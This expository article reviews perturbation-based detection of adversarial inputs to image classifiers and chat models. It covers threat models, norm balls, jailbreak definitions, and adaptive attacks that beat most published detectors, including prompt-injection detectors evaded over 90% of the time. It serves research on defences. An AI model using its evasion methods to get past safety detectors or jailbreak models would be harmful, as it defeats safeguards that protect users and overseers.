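# Detecting adversarial inputs by perturbing them and measuring how a model's representations shift

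## What is an adversarial input, and why might disturbing it again reveal it?

An adversarial input is an input designed to make a machine-learning model give a wrong or forbidden output. One example is a photograph with pixel changes too faint for a person to see that make an image model name the wrong animal. Another is a prompt worded to get a chat model to answer a request that its developer trained it to refuse. Spammers were already using such inputs to get past learned filters in the early 2000s, and research on adversarial inputs to neural networks grew rapidly from around 2013.

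One family of defences tries to detect adversarial inputs as they arrive. The defender disturbs each input slightly, runs the model on both versions and compares the results. The defender hopes that adversarial inputs are fragile, so that a small disturbance changes the model's answer or internal state more than it would for an ordinary input.

### From input to answer

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into classes. It receives an image as a list of numbers, such as 784 numbers for a 28-by-28-pixel grey picture of a handwritten digit. The classifier computes a score for every class, and its answer is the class with the highest score. The softmax function usually turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one. With two classes, a single score is enough, and its sign decides the answer. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the top two scores tie, so a tiny change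 to one of these inputs can switch the answer.

A neural network computes its scores in layers. Each layer combines the numbers from the previous layer using learned weights and outputs a new list of numbers, or vector. The vector at a given layer is the model's representation of the input, h(x). Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that random combinations of the numbers in a layer were as easy to interpret as single numbers. They took this as a sign that the meaning is in the whole vector, which is a reason to measure how far the whole vector moves instead of tracking single entries.

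A language model must first convert text into numbers. It cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector for each, called the token's embedding. The layers then work much as they do for images, except that there is a representation for every token. A chat model's final scores rank the possible next tokens, and the model writes its reply one token at a time. The boundary that matters for safety, between refusing and complying, therefore depends on the whole reply and can't be read from any single score.

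Training fits a model's weights to examples, and the model can fail on inputs too unlike them. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a cat-and-dog classifier that is shown a fish. Failures on adversarial inputs are more surprising, because these inputs can look exactly like the training examples to a person.

### Small changes, wrong answers

In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first presented in 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) altered a picture of a "3" until a linear classifier classified it as a "7". They then attacked detectors of malicious PDF files, a more practical target. Adding five to ten keywords to a file was almost always enough to get it past a linear detector.

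Szegedy and colleagues showed that small, deliberate changes to an image can make a neural network misclassify it, and called the altered images "adversarial examples". They compared these changes with random noise on handwritten digits, using pixel values from 0 to 1. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, yet the classifier still got 51% of them right. Deliberate changes averaging about 0.06 per pixel reduced accuracy to zero. The researchers described adversarial examples as lying in low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an image will rarely hit.

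*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) shows why a tiny chosen change can have more effect than a huge random one. Take a linear score, which multiplies each of n pixels by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose the weights have average size m and the attacker can move each pixel by at most ε. If every pixel moves by ε in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by εmn. If the directions are random, most contributions cancel, and for weights of equal size the typical shift is only εm√n. For a 784-pixel digit, the chosen change is therefore 28 times as effective as a random one of the same size, and the gap widens with the number of pixels. The paper also includes a photograph that GoogLeNet, a large image network of the time, labelled differently after a change that moved no pixel by more than the smallest step an 8-bit image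 file can store.

*On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations* (Metzen, Genewein and colleagues, 2017) describes a rival account from Tanay and Griffin, who constructed classes of images on which a linear classifier does not have this weakness. They attribute the weakness to a decision boundary that runs close to the data at a slight tilt, so that a short step crosses it. The disagreement matters less for detection because, on both accounts, a short, well-aimed step is enough to cross the boundary. The weakness has persisted through more than a decade of attempted repairs (see *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, 2026).

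Jailbreak prompts are the chat-model counterpart. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) defines a jailbreak as a prompting strategy meant to get around a model's built-in safety mechanisms, for instance through role-play or hidden intent. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests the safeguards of leading models. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) lists universal jailbreaks, which work across a range of harmful requests, for every system it had tested. These jailbreaks are getting harder to find. According to Computer Weekly, the time AISI's testers needed rose from minutes to several hours over successive generations of models.

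The parallel with images is loose because an attacker can write a jailbreak prompt from scratch. An adversarial image can be compared with its original to measure how far the attacker moved it, but a prompt written from scratch has no original and need not be a small change to any existing text.

### Three perturbations and one test

The word "perturbation" covers three different things in this literature. The attacker's perturbation, δ, is the change an attacker makes before the model receives the input. The defender never sees δ on its own, only the finished input x. Random noise is a change the defender adds to x, drawn without regard to the model: a faint grain over an image, say, or the removal of a few words picked by lot. The defender can also search for a change, using the model's own gradients to find a small step that moves its output a lot. Such a search is in effect a second attack,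 run by the defender on an input that may already carry a first one. The symbol η stands for the defender's perturbation, random or searched. (Papers differ on the letters. Goodfellow and colleagues write η for the attacker's change.)

The general test is short:

s(x) = distance between h(x) and h(x + η)

The defender runs the model on x and again on x + η, then measures how far the representation moved to get a score s. If η is random, the defender averages the score over several draws. To set the threshold, the defender computes s for a large batch of ordinary inputs and picks a value that only a few of them exceed, perhaps 5%. Any new input that scores higher is flagged. Much of the method's appeal is that setting the threshold this way requires no examples of attacks.

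Tuck and Verma (2025) apply this to text in *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*. Their η masks one word, and h(x) is the average of the last layer's token vectors. They measure the shift by cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two vectors and ignores their lengths. Averaged over their experiments, masking a word moved the representation of an ordinary text by 0.014 and that of an attacked text by 0.028. Choosing the words at random gave nearly the same ratio as choosing the important ones. Individual texts can still overlap considerably when the averages differ by a factor of two, and in about one experiment in nine the attacked texts were no less stable than the ordinary ones. Tuck and Verma train a small network on the pattern of shifts across the words rather than relying on a threshold alone.

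Many methods apply the same idea without looking at a hidden layer. *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images* (Yu, Hu and colleagues, 2019) describes Feature Squeezing as smoothing an image or coarsening its colours and measuring the change in the output probabilities. *The Odds are Odd* (2019) tests how class scores behave under noise. Other detectors track the loss, the number that training is meant to reduce, and look for inputs around which it rises steeply. Some detectors instead read the hidden layers without disturbing anything. *What Intermediate Layers Know*, for example, follows the model's uncertainty from token to token at a middle layer.

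### A worked example

A linear classifier with two classes has a flat boundary. Suppose an ordinary input lies 2 units from this boundary, on the correct side. An attacker moves the input 2.1 units straight towards the boundary, so it ends up 0.1 units past it with the wrong label. The defender then adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ = 0.5 to every coordinate.

Only the part of the noise that points at the boundary can change the label. That part follows a normal distribution with the same standard deviation, 0.5, whether the input has three coordinates or three million. The chance that noise carries an input across a boundary at distance d is therefore

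Φ(−d/σ)

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. The ordinary input gives Φ(−4), about 0.003%. For the attacked input it is Φ(−0.2), about 42%. If the defender makes 100 noisy copies of each, the ordinary input will almost certainly keep its label in all of them, while the attacked one will lose its label in roughly 42.

Real networks do not have flat boundaries, but the formula is fairly accurate near ordinary images. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) applied it in reverse, using the error rate under noise to predict the distance to the nearest error. For most images tested, the nearest error that an attack could find was about as far away as predicted.

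In *Persistent Classification*, Bell, Glickenstein and colleagues (2024) directly measured how fragile attacked images are. They recorded each image's "persistence", the largest noise level up to which at least 70% of noisy copies keep their label. For goldfinch photographs and the image network VGG16, the average was 0.0146 for natural images and 0.0011 for attacked ones. For AlexNet, an older network, the averages were 0.0155 and 0.0049. When they moved in a straight line from a natural image to its attacked version, persistence dropped sharply just where the label changed. A flat boundary would not produce that drop, since points equally far from it on either side are equally stable. They infer that the boundary curves in favour of the natural class, which helps the defender.

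If h is linear, then h(x + η) − h(x) depends only on η, so the same disturbance moves the representations of adversarial and ordinary inputs equally far, and only the label behaves differently. A test on a hidden layer can therefore work only if the network is nonlinear in a way that stretches small changes more around adversarial inputs than around ordinary ones. Tuck and Verma hypothesized that networks do this and found support for it in their texts. The hypothesis is slightly at odds with Goodfellow and colleagues' view that networks are vulnerable because they are so nearly linear.

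### The attacker can keep going

Nothing forces an attacker to stop 0.1 units past the boundary. In the linear example, the signal fades quickly as the input goes deeper:

| Distance past the boundary | Total distance the attacker moves the input | Noisy copies that change label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.1 | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 16% |
| 1 | 3 | 2.3% |
| 2 | 4 | 0.003% |

At 2 units past, the attacked input is exactly as stable as the ordinary one, so the noise test can't tell them apart. Getting there requires a change nearly twice as large. Whether the attacker can make that change depends on the perturbation set, the collection of changes that the defender assumes an attacker can make.

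Biggio and colleagues had already advised attackers to aim for a confident mistake, because a sample that only just crosses the decision boundary is easy to thwart by adjusting the threshold. Bell and colleagues found the same effect when no one was trying to evade a detector. On handwritten digits, their simplest networks, which had a single layer, needed such large changes before they failed that the attacked digits were more stable than natural ones. In one such network, average persistence was 1.68 for attacked digits and 0.93 for natural ones. A noise test with its threshold set in the usual direction would have passed the attacks and flagged the genuine digits.

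Yu and colleagues deliberately built images that fooled a classifier and also stayed stable under noise. After about 100 steps of optimisation, the noise test could no longer separate them from real photographs. They then added a second test, which searches for a perturbation that changes the classifier's label. Natural images lie close to a class boundary in some direction, so the search changes their label within a few steps. An image deep inside the wrong class takes many more steps, so high stability is also grounds for suspicion.

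### Scoring a detector

The detection rate is the share of adversarial inputs that a detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of ordinary inputs that it flags by mistake. Neither means much alone, since a detector that flags everything has a detection rate of 100%. Yu and colleagues report a detection rate of 49% at a false positive rate of 20% against attackers who knew the detector and adapted to it.

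Lowering the threshold raises both rates, and plotting one against the other for every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic curve. The area under it, AUROC, is the chance that a random adversarial input scores above a random ordinary one. Suppose that three adversarial inputs change label in 42, 16 and 2 of their 100 noisy copies, and three ordinary inputs in 0, 1 and 3. The adversarial input scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. A useless detector gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. A value below 0.5 means that ordinary inputs tend to score higher than adversarial ones, as they would have for Bell and colleagues' single-layer networks.

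AUROC gives weight to every threshold, including those no operator could accept. If a service receives 100,000 prompts a day and 100 of them are adversarial, a detector with a 90% detection rate and a 5% false positive rate flags 90 adversarial prompts and 4,995 ordinary ones, so fewer than one in fifty flagged prompts is adversarial.

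## How is the attacker's perturbation modelled?

In the linear example, the noise test caught an attacker who moved an input 2.1 units but missed one who moved it 4. Any claim about a detector therefore depends on assumptions about how far, and in what ways, an attacker can move an input. Security researchers call these assumptions a threat model. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, divide it into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. They argue that without a threat model, a claimed defence is either impossible or trivially easy to falsify.

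### The worst change in a set

The standard formulation comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. For an input x with correct label y, they fix a set S of allowed changes and let the attacker pick the worst one:

maximise L(x + δ, y) over all δ in S

The loss L is high when the model gives the correct label a low probability. An attacker who wants one particular wrong label instead lowers the loss for that label. Usually the attacker picks a new δ for each input, though some attackers look for a single "universal" δ that works on most inputs. If the maximum loss over S is low, no perturbation in S can fool the model.

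Finding the exact maximum is NP-hard in most practical cases, according to *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025). This means that no known method finds it efficiently in general. An attack gives only a lower bound on this maximum, and a certificate gives an upper bound.

The usual attack on images is projected gradient descent, which repeatedly takes small steps in the direction that raises the loss and moves δ back into S whenever a step leaves it. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points on each of several digits and small photographs. The final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. This is decent evidence that gradient methods weren't missing a much more harmful perturbation, though an isolated one could still exist.

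### Three ways to measure size

For images, S is usually a ball, meaning all changes whose size is at most some limit ε. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) lists three widely used measures of size, or norms:

- L0 counts how many values change at all. An attacker with an L0 limit can repaint a few pixels in any colour but must leave the rest alone.
- L2 is ordinary straight-line length, √(δ₁² + … + δₙ²). The attacker can spend this budget on a few large changes or a great many tiny ones.
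- L∞ (L-infinity) is the largest change to any single value. The attacker can alter the entire image, but no value by more than ε.

The numerical limit on a perturbation also depends on the pixel scale. *Foolbox* (2017), a software toolkit for running attacks, divides each change by the range of allowed values, so a limit means the same whether pixels run from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 255.

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. A common L∞ limit of 8/255 lets each value change by up to 8 of the 255 steps in an 8-bit image. If every value changes by that much, the L2 length of the change is 8/255 × √150,528, or about 12.2. Turning a black square of 7 by 7 pixels white in the same image changes only 147 values, each by the full range of 1, and the L2 length is √147, or about 12.1.

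| Norm | Every value moves by 8/255 | A 7-by-7 black square turns white |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | 150,528 | 147 |
| L2 | 12.2 | 12.1 |
| L∞ | 0.031 | 1 |

The two changes, a faint grain over the whole picture and a white block, have almost the same L2 norm. An L∞ limit of 8/255 allows only the grain, while an L0 limit of 147 allows only the block.

A claim that a detector is "robust to small changes" is therefore unclear unless it names the norm. An L2 change of 0.5, spread evenly over the same 224-by-224 image, moves each value by about a third of one 8-bit step. A detector that works up to that limit may still fail against L∞ changes of 8/255, whose L2 length can be 24 times as great. Carlini and colleagues ask attackers to respect the limits that a defence states. If a defence claims to withstand L2 changes of up to 1.5, beating it with L∞ changes below 0.1 is useful research but doesn't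 disprove the claim, because those changes could have an L2 length of nearly 39 on the same image.

The ball represents the assumption that perturbations within it are too small to change the correct answer. None of the norms exactly captures which perturbations preserve the answer, and *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* states that no distance metric perfectly matches human perception.

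### Changes to text

Words can't be changed by small fractions, so most perturbation sets for text are lists of allowed edits. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019), the attacker can replace words with permitted substitutes. If each word in a ten-word sentence has eight substitutes, there are nine choices per position, including the original word, and 9¹⁰ (about 3.5 billion) possible sentences. Checking a thousand per second would take about 40 days. For a twenty-word sentence, the count is about 12 billion billion.

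A set of allowed synonym substitutions is precise, but its quality depends on the synonym list. For example, "spicy" can replace "hot" in a sentence about curry but not in one about the weather. The set also excludes added words, changes in word order and rewrites of the whole sentence.

Character edits cover typing errors and deliberate misspellings. In a sentence of 50 letters, an attacker can replace one letter in 1,250 ways and two letters in another 765,625. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019) covers both characters and synonyms, and models the substitutions as a simplex, a triangle generalised to any number of dimensions, which replaces a huge list of separate texts with one continuous region. The number of edits is a poor measure of how much the meaning changes. Changing one letter turns "the shop is now open" into "the shop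 is not open", while a paraphrase can change nearly every letter and keep the meaning.

An attacker can also leave the original text unchanged and add text to it. *MixAT* (2025) describes attacks that append an optimised suffix to a request, alongside attacks that rephrase the request. The natural limit on a suffix is its length in tokens, but even 20 tokens allow 10¹⁰⁰ possible suffixes with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. The exact limit matters when comparing results. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2023) warns that small differences between evaluations, such as the number of tokens the attacker can control, can change the outcome considerably.

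*MixAT* also describes continuous attacks, which skip the text and add δ directly to the token embeddings, subject to a norm limit. The tools used for images, including norm balls and projected gradient descent, then apply here too. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) explains that searching over actual prompts takes a lot of computation because it requires trial and error among discrete tokens. Continuous attacks are attractive because gradients lead quickly to a damaging embedding.

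However, the altered vectors may not correspond to real tokens, in which case an attacker can't enter them as text. *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (2025) reports that replacing each vector of an optimised embedding with the nearest real token often introduces too much error for the attack to work.

An embedding ball thus contains many points that no prompt can reach, but it leaves out every version of the prompt with extra tokens, and a small ball may contain no real sentence except the original. Results differ on whether training a model against embedding changes also protects it against text attacks. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026) reports that earlier work of this kind considerably improved robustness to text attacks with orders of magnitude less compute.

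*SecPO* (2026) reports a less favourable result for prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that a model reads while doing another task. Attacks succeeded 1.8% of the time against a Llama model trained on a fixed set of text attacks, and between 2.2% and 7.0% of the time against six variants trained with embedding changes. The experiment shows that embedding training doesn't always help, but it doesn't show that such training is useless, because the 1.8% baseline left little room for improvement.

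### Prompts with no original

A jailbreak prompt written from scratch has no original x to put into the image formula, and the set S and the correct label y are also hard to define.

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, explain why the limit on distance made sense for images. Replacing a photograph of a cat with one of a dog is not an interesting attack, because the right answer changes too. If the altered image has to stay close to the original photograph, "cat" remains the right answer. A chat model, by contrast, should never produce certain harmful content, whatever the prompt. The attacker can therefore use any prompt, and there is no obvious starting prompt to measure distance from.

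The label is just as hard to define, because a model can refuse a request in many acceptable ways. Schwinn and colleagues also point to replies that fall between refusal and harm, such as one that agrees to help and then gives wrong information. People disagree about how to label such replies. Researchers commonly use another language model to judge them, but it also makes mistakes.

What does stay fixed is the attacker's aim. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, describe a jailbreak as a transformation of a harmful request that the model would normally refuse. The judge compares the model's reply with the original request and never sees the transformed prompt, whose wording may have changed beyond recognition. If g is the attacker's goal and M(p) the model's reply to a prompt p, the counterpart of the image formula is roughly:

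maximise Judge(M(p), g) over all prompts p that the attacker can write

Other definitions don't even require an original request. *AISA* (2026) defines a jailbreak as any user prompt that elicits harmful, unsafe or policy-violating content. This covers prompts written from scratch, but also prompts that elicit such content by accident. Read literally, it includes prompts that contain harmful text and ask the model to repeat it, which Rando and colleagues dismiss as a trivial attack that reveals no new weakness.

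*DoubtProbe* (2026) defines a successful prompt as one that gets past the detector and still carries enough of the harmful intent to produce an unsafe reply. The attacker can therefore disguise a request only so much before the intent is lost. This limit may be the closest thing jailbreaks have to an ε, but nobody can state it as a number.

The maximisation is also harder for prompts than for images. Rando and colleagues describe automated search over prompts as extremely inefficient and close to random search, and in early 2025 human experts were still finding stronger attacks than the algorithms. A failed image search from thousands of starting points is fairly good evidence that no attack exists, but a failed prompt search may only mean that the search was poor.

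### Attempts to draw a boundary anyway

One option is to study a restricted set of attacks. Rando and colleagues mention jailbreaks limited to a prefix of fixed length, or to bounded changes to a sentence, as possible counterparts of the norm ball, and note that the field has largely avoided them. A length limit makes defences comparable but leaves out attacks that reword the request itself. Schwinn and colleagues cite work in which putting a request into the past tense got past most leading models of the time. People found this weakness after automated attacks had missed it.

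A perturbation set that includes every rewrite that preserves meaning would cover the past-tense trick. But someone has to decide which rewrites preserve meaning, and any error in that judgement becomes an error in the set. The set would still miss an attacker who splits a harmful request into several innocent questions, since none of those questions has the same meaning as the original request.

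*An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) limits how improbable a prompt can be, based on how often short sequences of words occur in ordinary text. This limit requires no original prompt for comparison, and it penalises the gibberish that optimised suffixes tend to contain. In the paper's experiments, attacks based on discrete optimisation could be adapted to the limit. A fluent role-play prompt would need little adaptation because it already resembles ordinary writing.

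Maloyan's thesis, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), treats localised attacks, which make small changes to a text, separately from other attacks. For localised attacks, Maloyan proves that a system's vulnerability is at most 1 − R, where R is the expected probability that its decision stays the same after such a change. If decisions stay the same 95% of the time, vulnerability is at most 5%. Because this bound is on a probability, it doesn't rule out a rare change that works, as a worst-case bound would. For attacks that aren't localised, Maloyan offers only a model fitted to data.

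Image researchers have also studied attacks that aren't confined to a ball of small changes around an original image. *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (2018) synthesises images from scratch, and these images got past defences built for small perturbations. *SCOOTER* (2025) formally defines such "unrestricted" inputs using the labels people give them. The definition assumes an original image with exactly one correct label, which the model gets right. Otherwise an attacker could claim success by changing nothing, or by getting the model to name a second object that is actually in the picture. Without the ball, human annotators have to check the results, and there is no longer a distance to report. The approach transfers poorly to chat models because it still depends on a correct label.

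Schwinn and colleagues would rather replace the attacker's goal than the boundary. They suggest, for example, training a model to withhold a key unless the prompt contains a predetermined trigger. Researchers then know that a successful input exists and can check success without a judge. Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge the objection that progress on this substitute task could create false confidence about real systems.

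### What the attacker knows

Two attackers with the same perturbation set can differ greatly in what they find inside it. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, distinguishes three levels of knowledge:

- A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture. NIST's definition also covers knowledge of any defences.
- A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about how the system works, but may be able to send it inputs and see the outputs.
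- A grey-box attacker is somewhere in between, and might know a model's architecture but not its weights, or its weights but not its training data.

It helps to separate what the attacker knows about the model from what they know about the detection test. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming that the attacker knows everything about both, citing Kerckhoffs' principle that a system should stay secure even when its design is public. The defender may still keep a small secret if it is easy to replace and impossible to extract by querying the system.

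Random noise passes this test if the defender draws new noise for every input. The attacker may know the threshold and that the detector adds Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5, but can't know the next draw. A random vector that the defender reuses would fail. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a fixed vector added to a network's output, which an attacker can recover by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

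Recent work on prompts often assumes much less about the attacker. *AISA* gives the attacker full access to local stand-in models for optimising prompts, but no knowledge of the defence around the target. *DoubtProbe* allows any text and lets the attacker see the final outcome, but not the weights or the detector's internal signals. The attacker can still use that outcome to revise a blocked prompt and try again. Xu and colleagues consider both black-box and white-box attackers.

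*AlcaTRAz* (2026), a defence that rewrites prompts before they reach the model, distinguishes between attackers who are unaware of the defence, those who know that one exists and those who know the exact rewriting rule. Its experiments replay fixed attacks, so they test the defence only against unaware attackers, and it claims no robustness against those who know the rule. Carlini and colleagues consider such a test the bare minimum and see no justification for studying an attacker who doesn't know about the defence. However, *AISA* describes people who write their own prompts or copy them from online forums as the most common case. Replaying old attacks does measure protection against copied prompts, but not against attackers who have studied the defence.

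### Do norm balls describe real attackers?

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) argued that real attackers mostly don't follow the rules that well over fifty papers had assumed. Under those rules, the attacker receives a random example that the model classifies correctly and may change it only within a small norm ball. Gilmer and colleagues looked for real attackers who would accept these rules, and sorted the cases they found by what the attacker is free to do.

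Gilmer and colleagues found no compelling case in which the attacker's altered input had to be indistinguishable from the original. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match must keep the fight watchable, but viewers won't mind if the picture is cropped or filmed from a television screen. A spammer has to deliver an advertisement but can design the image around it from scratch. A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone can show the camera anything. An attacker who plays a sound to a voice assistant might need it to seem innocent to people nearby, but it doesn't have to resemble any particular recording.

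They also criticised the norm ball as a measure of what people notice. Viewers barely notice when an image shifts sideways by one pixel, but for most images this is a large change in any of these norms. The much-discussed attacker who alters a stop sign to confuse self-driving cars could instead knock the sign over, which is easier and always works.

Carlini and colleagues, including Ian Goodfellow, who also co-wrote the critique, accepted much of this but replied that the ball is a minimum test. Withstanding small norm-bounded changes doesn't make a model safe from realistic attacks, but a model that fails against such small changes will almost certainly fail against realistic attacks too. Rando and colleagues likewise call robustness within the ball necessary but not sufficient.

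The reply is sound when the real attacker can make every change in the ball. Gilmer and colleagues themselves note that a stronger attacker can always mimic a weaker one. The person pirating the boxing match can add faint grain to the video as easily as crop it, so a copyright filter that the grain defeats is vulnerable. The reply is weaker for the stop sign, because the attacker doesn't control individual pixels in the car's camera, and a faint pattern may not survive a change of light or angle. It is weaker still for malware, where an arbitrary small edit can stop the program from working.

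For chat models, the same reasoning favours defining the perturbation limit on text rather than on embeddings. Anyone who can type a prompt can add a 20-token suffix or swap a word for its synonym, so a detector that misses those changes will still miss them when the attacker can write anything. A detector's failure on an embedding change is weaker evidence that an attacker could evade it, because there may be no prompt that produces that change.

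## What does it mean for a detector to be robust?

A definition of robustness needs a perturbation set, which describes what an attacker can do to an input, and a criterion for when a detector has failed. Unlike a plain classifier, which can only be right or wrong about an input, a classifier with a detector can also reject it, so the criterion has to cover when a rejection counts as a failure.

### The worst case with a reject option

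Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, treats the classifier and its detector as a single system f. Given an input, f outputs either a class or the symbol ⊥, which means "rejected". With the noise test, for example, f outputs ⊥ whenever the score s(x) is above the threshold. The system is robust on an input x with correct label y if it meets two conditions:

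- f(x) = y, so the system classifies the clean input correctly.
- f(x + δ) is either y or ⊥ for every perturbation δ of size at most ε.

The robust risk with detection is the share of ordinary inputs on which the system breaks at least one of these conditions. For example, suppose that without any attack, a system misclassifies 5 of 100 test images and rejects another 5. For 20 of the remaining 90, some δ within the limit produces a wrong label that the detector doesn't flag. The robust risk with detection is then (5 + 5 + 20)/100, or 30%.

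Rejecting a clean input counts as an error because otherwise a system that rejected everything would have a robust risk of zero. The definition gives a false alarm the same weight as a wrong answer, which won't suit every use. A bank, for example, might rather reject ten readable cheques than misread one.

A detector loses no points for rejecting a perturbed input, even if the perturbation is harmless and the classifier would have answered correctly. A detector that rejects every slightly blurred photograph can therefore score well if the clean test set contains only sharp ones. The result depends on whether that test set resembles the inputs people send.

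Most detection papers report something much weaker, the average detection rate on a fixed set of known attacks. Suppose researchers run ten attacks on each of 100 images, and each attack gets past the detector on 5 images. The average detection rate is 95%. But if no two attacks succeed on the same image, 50 images have an attack that works, so the robust risk is at least 50%, because an attacker can choose whichever δ works for each image. The risk could be higher, because the ten attacks are a tiny sample of the perturbation set.

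Tramèr converts published results into the new measure by adding three error rates: the false positive rate, the share of adversarial inputs missed, and the classifier's ordinary error rate. For one 2021 detector for small photographs, these were 20%, 19% and 5%, so the robust risk should be at most 44%. The sum can overstate the risk because it can count an image twice. It can also understate the risk, because the 19% comes from attacks the detector's developers tried, and Tramèr thought a stronger attack would probably break the detector. An AUROC alone can't be converted, since it doesn't give the error rates at any particular threshold. Tramèr wanted a measure comparable with ordinary robust risk to prove that detecting adversarial inputs is about as hard as classifying them correctly at half the distance.

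### Success against a chat model

For a chat model, an attack with a forbidden goal g succeeds only if the detector doesn't flag the prompt and the model's reply achieves g. The attack fails if the model refuses a prompt that got past the detector, or if the detector flags a prompt that would have produced a harmful reply.

A forbidden request has no clean version that the model should answer, so the part of the definition about clean inputs needs a separate measurement. A chat detector should therefore be evaluated on both the share of forbidden goals for which some prompt succeeds and the share of ordinary prompts that the detector flags.

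If the attacker can write anything, the attack success rate may be close to 100% for every current system. But AISI found that two models released six months apart differed by a factor of 40 in the expert effort needed to jailbreak them for certain kinds of request. A pass-or-fail measure would hide that difference, so it helps to report the success rate together with the hours, queries or computing time the attacker was allowed.

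Some evaluations count an attack as a success whenever the detector misses it, whatever the model behind the detector would do. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) does this to compare detectors of prompt injection. The choice is reasonable for that purpose, because the result doesn't depend on which model the detectors protect, but it overstates the danger when the model would have refused anyway.

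Multiplying the detector's miss rate by the model's failure rate gives the overall success rate of attacks only if the two failures are independent. In that case, if the detector misses 10% of attacks and 10% work on the model, only 1% should succeed. But an attacker will look for prompts that cause both failures. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks that repeatedly got past both the model and the detectors, even when several detectors were used together.

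Judging the reply also introduces errors. Nasr and colleagues checked all their successful attacks by hand because automatic judges are models that an attack can fool. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) checked 40 replies that an automatic judge had labelled harmful and found that only 3 met a stricter standard of actionable harm. They therefore report how many attack prompts their detectors catch and make no claim about how much harm the detectors prevent.

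### Thirteen defences, tested again

Without a certificate, researchers estimate a detector's worst-case performance by attacking it as hard as they can, and a weak attack can make the detector look more robust than it is. Catching an attack designed for an undefended classifier is little evidence that the detector will catch an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the defence.

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report that hardly any defences were tested against adaptive attacks in 2017, about a third were in 2018, and nearly all were by 2020. To find out whether the newer defences were robust, they chose thirteen from leading machine-learning conferences, each illustrating a different idea. Developers had already tested almost all of these defences against their own adaptive attacks. Two of the thirteen were perturbation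 detectors discussed earlier, *The Odds are Odd* and the two-test detector of Yu and colleagues.

All thirteen defences were substantially weaker than claimed, and most added no robustness over an undefended or baseline model. The attacks stayed within the limits that each defence's developers had set. The researchers contacted every group of developers before publishing, and all but one replied and acknowledged that the attacks worked.

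The thirteen defences weren't a random sample, so the result isn't a failure rate for defences in general. Tramèr and colleagues also acknowledge that some of the underlying techniques could help in another form. Still, they reported on every defence they had initially selected, and they needed no new attack methods, which means the defences' developers already had the right tools but had used them badly.

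One common mistake was to reuse an adaptive attack that had beaten an earlier defence, instead of adapting it to the new one. Another was to make the attack as complicated as the defence. The successful attacks were consistently simpler than the ones the developers had tried, partly because it is easier to work out why a simple attack has failed. A defence with many parts often depends on only one or two of them, so an evaluator should find those first.

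A less obvious mistake is to have an attack maximise a quantity that doesn't measure its success well. A higher value should mean a better attack. In several evaluations it didn't, so even a perfect search would have returned inputs that failed as attacks, and the developers could easily mistake those failures for robustness. Tramèr and colleagues also advise trying more than one search method and giving each enough steps.

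Some developers combined their defences with adversarial training, in which a model learns from examples altered by an attack. Many of these combinations were less robust than adversarial training alone. If the attack used in training rarely finds adversarial inputs, the model doesn't learn to resist stronger attacks.

AI agents can now automate some adaptive attacks. Tramèr and colleagues had concluded that this couldn't be done, because no single strategy worked on all thirteen defences. In *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), an AI agent broke 18 of 24 image defences written as exercises but only 9 of 51 taken from real research code. *Claudini* (2026) describes AI agents that invent new attack algorithms without human involvement. These algorithms beat more than 30 existing methods for jailbreaks and prompt injection when the attacker had access to the model's internals. The paper proposes such automated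 research as the minimum standard for evaluating a defence.

### Evaluation guidance since 2025

Early research on chat models repeated the mistakes of image research. Nasr and colleagues found that most defences had been tested against either a fixed list of old attack prompts or a weak automated search. When they tailored attacks to 12 recent defences, the attack success rate was above 90% for most of them, although most of the 12 had rates near zero in their original evaluations.

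Four of the 12 were stand-alone detectors. The adaptive search succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of them and 71% of the time against the fourth, PIGuard. The attacker could see each detector's confidence score as well as its decision, which is more than many real services reveal, but human attackers also got past all four.

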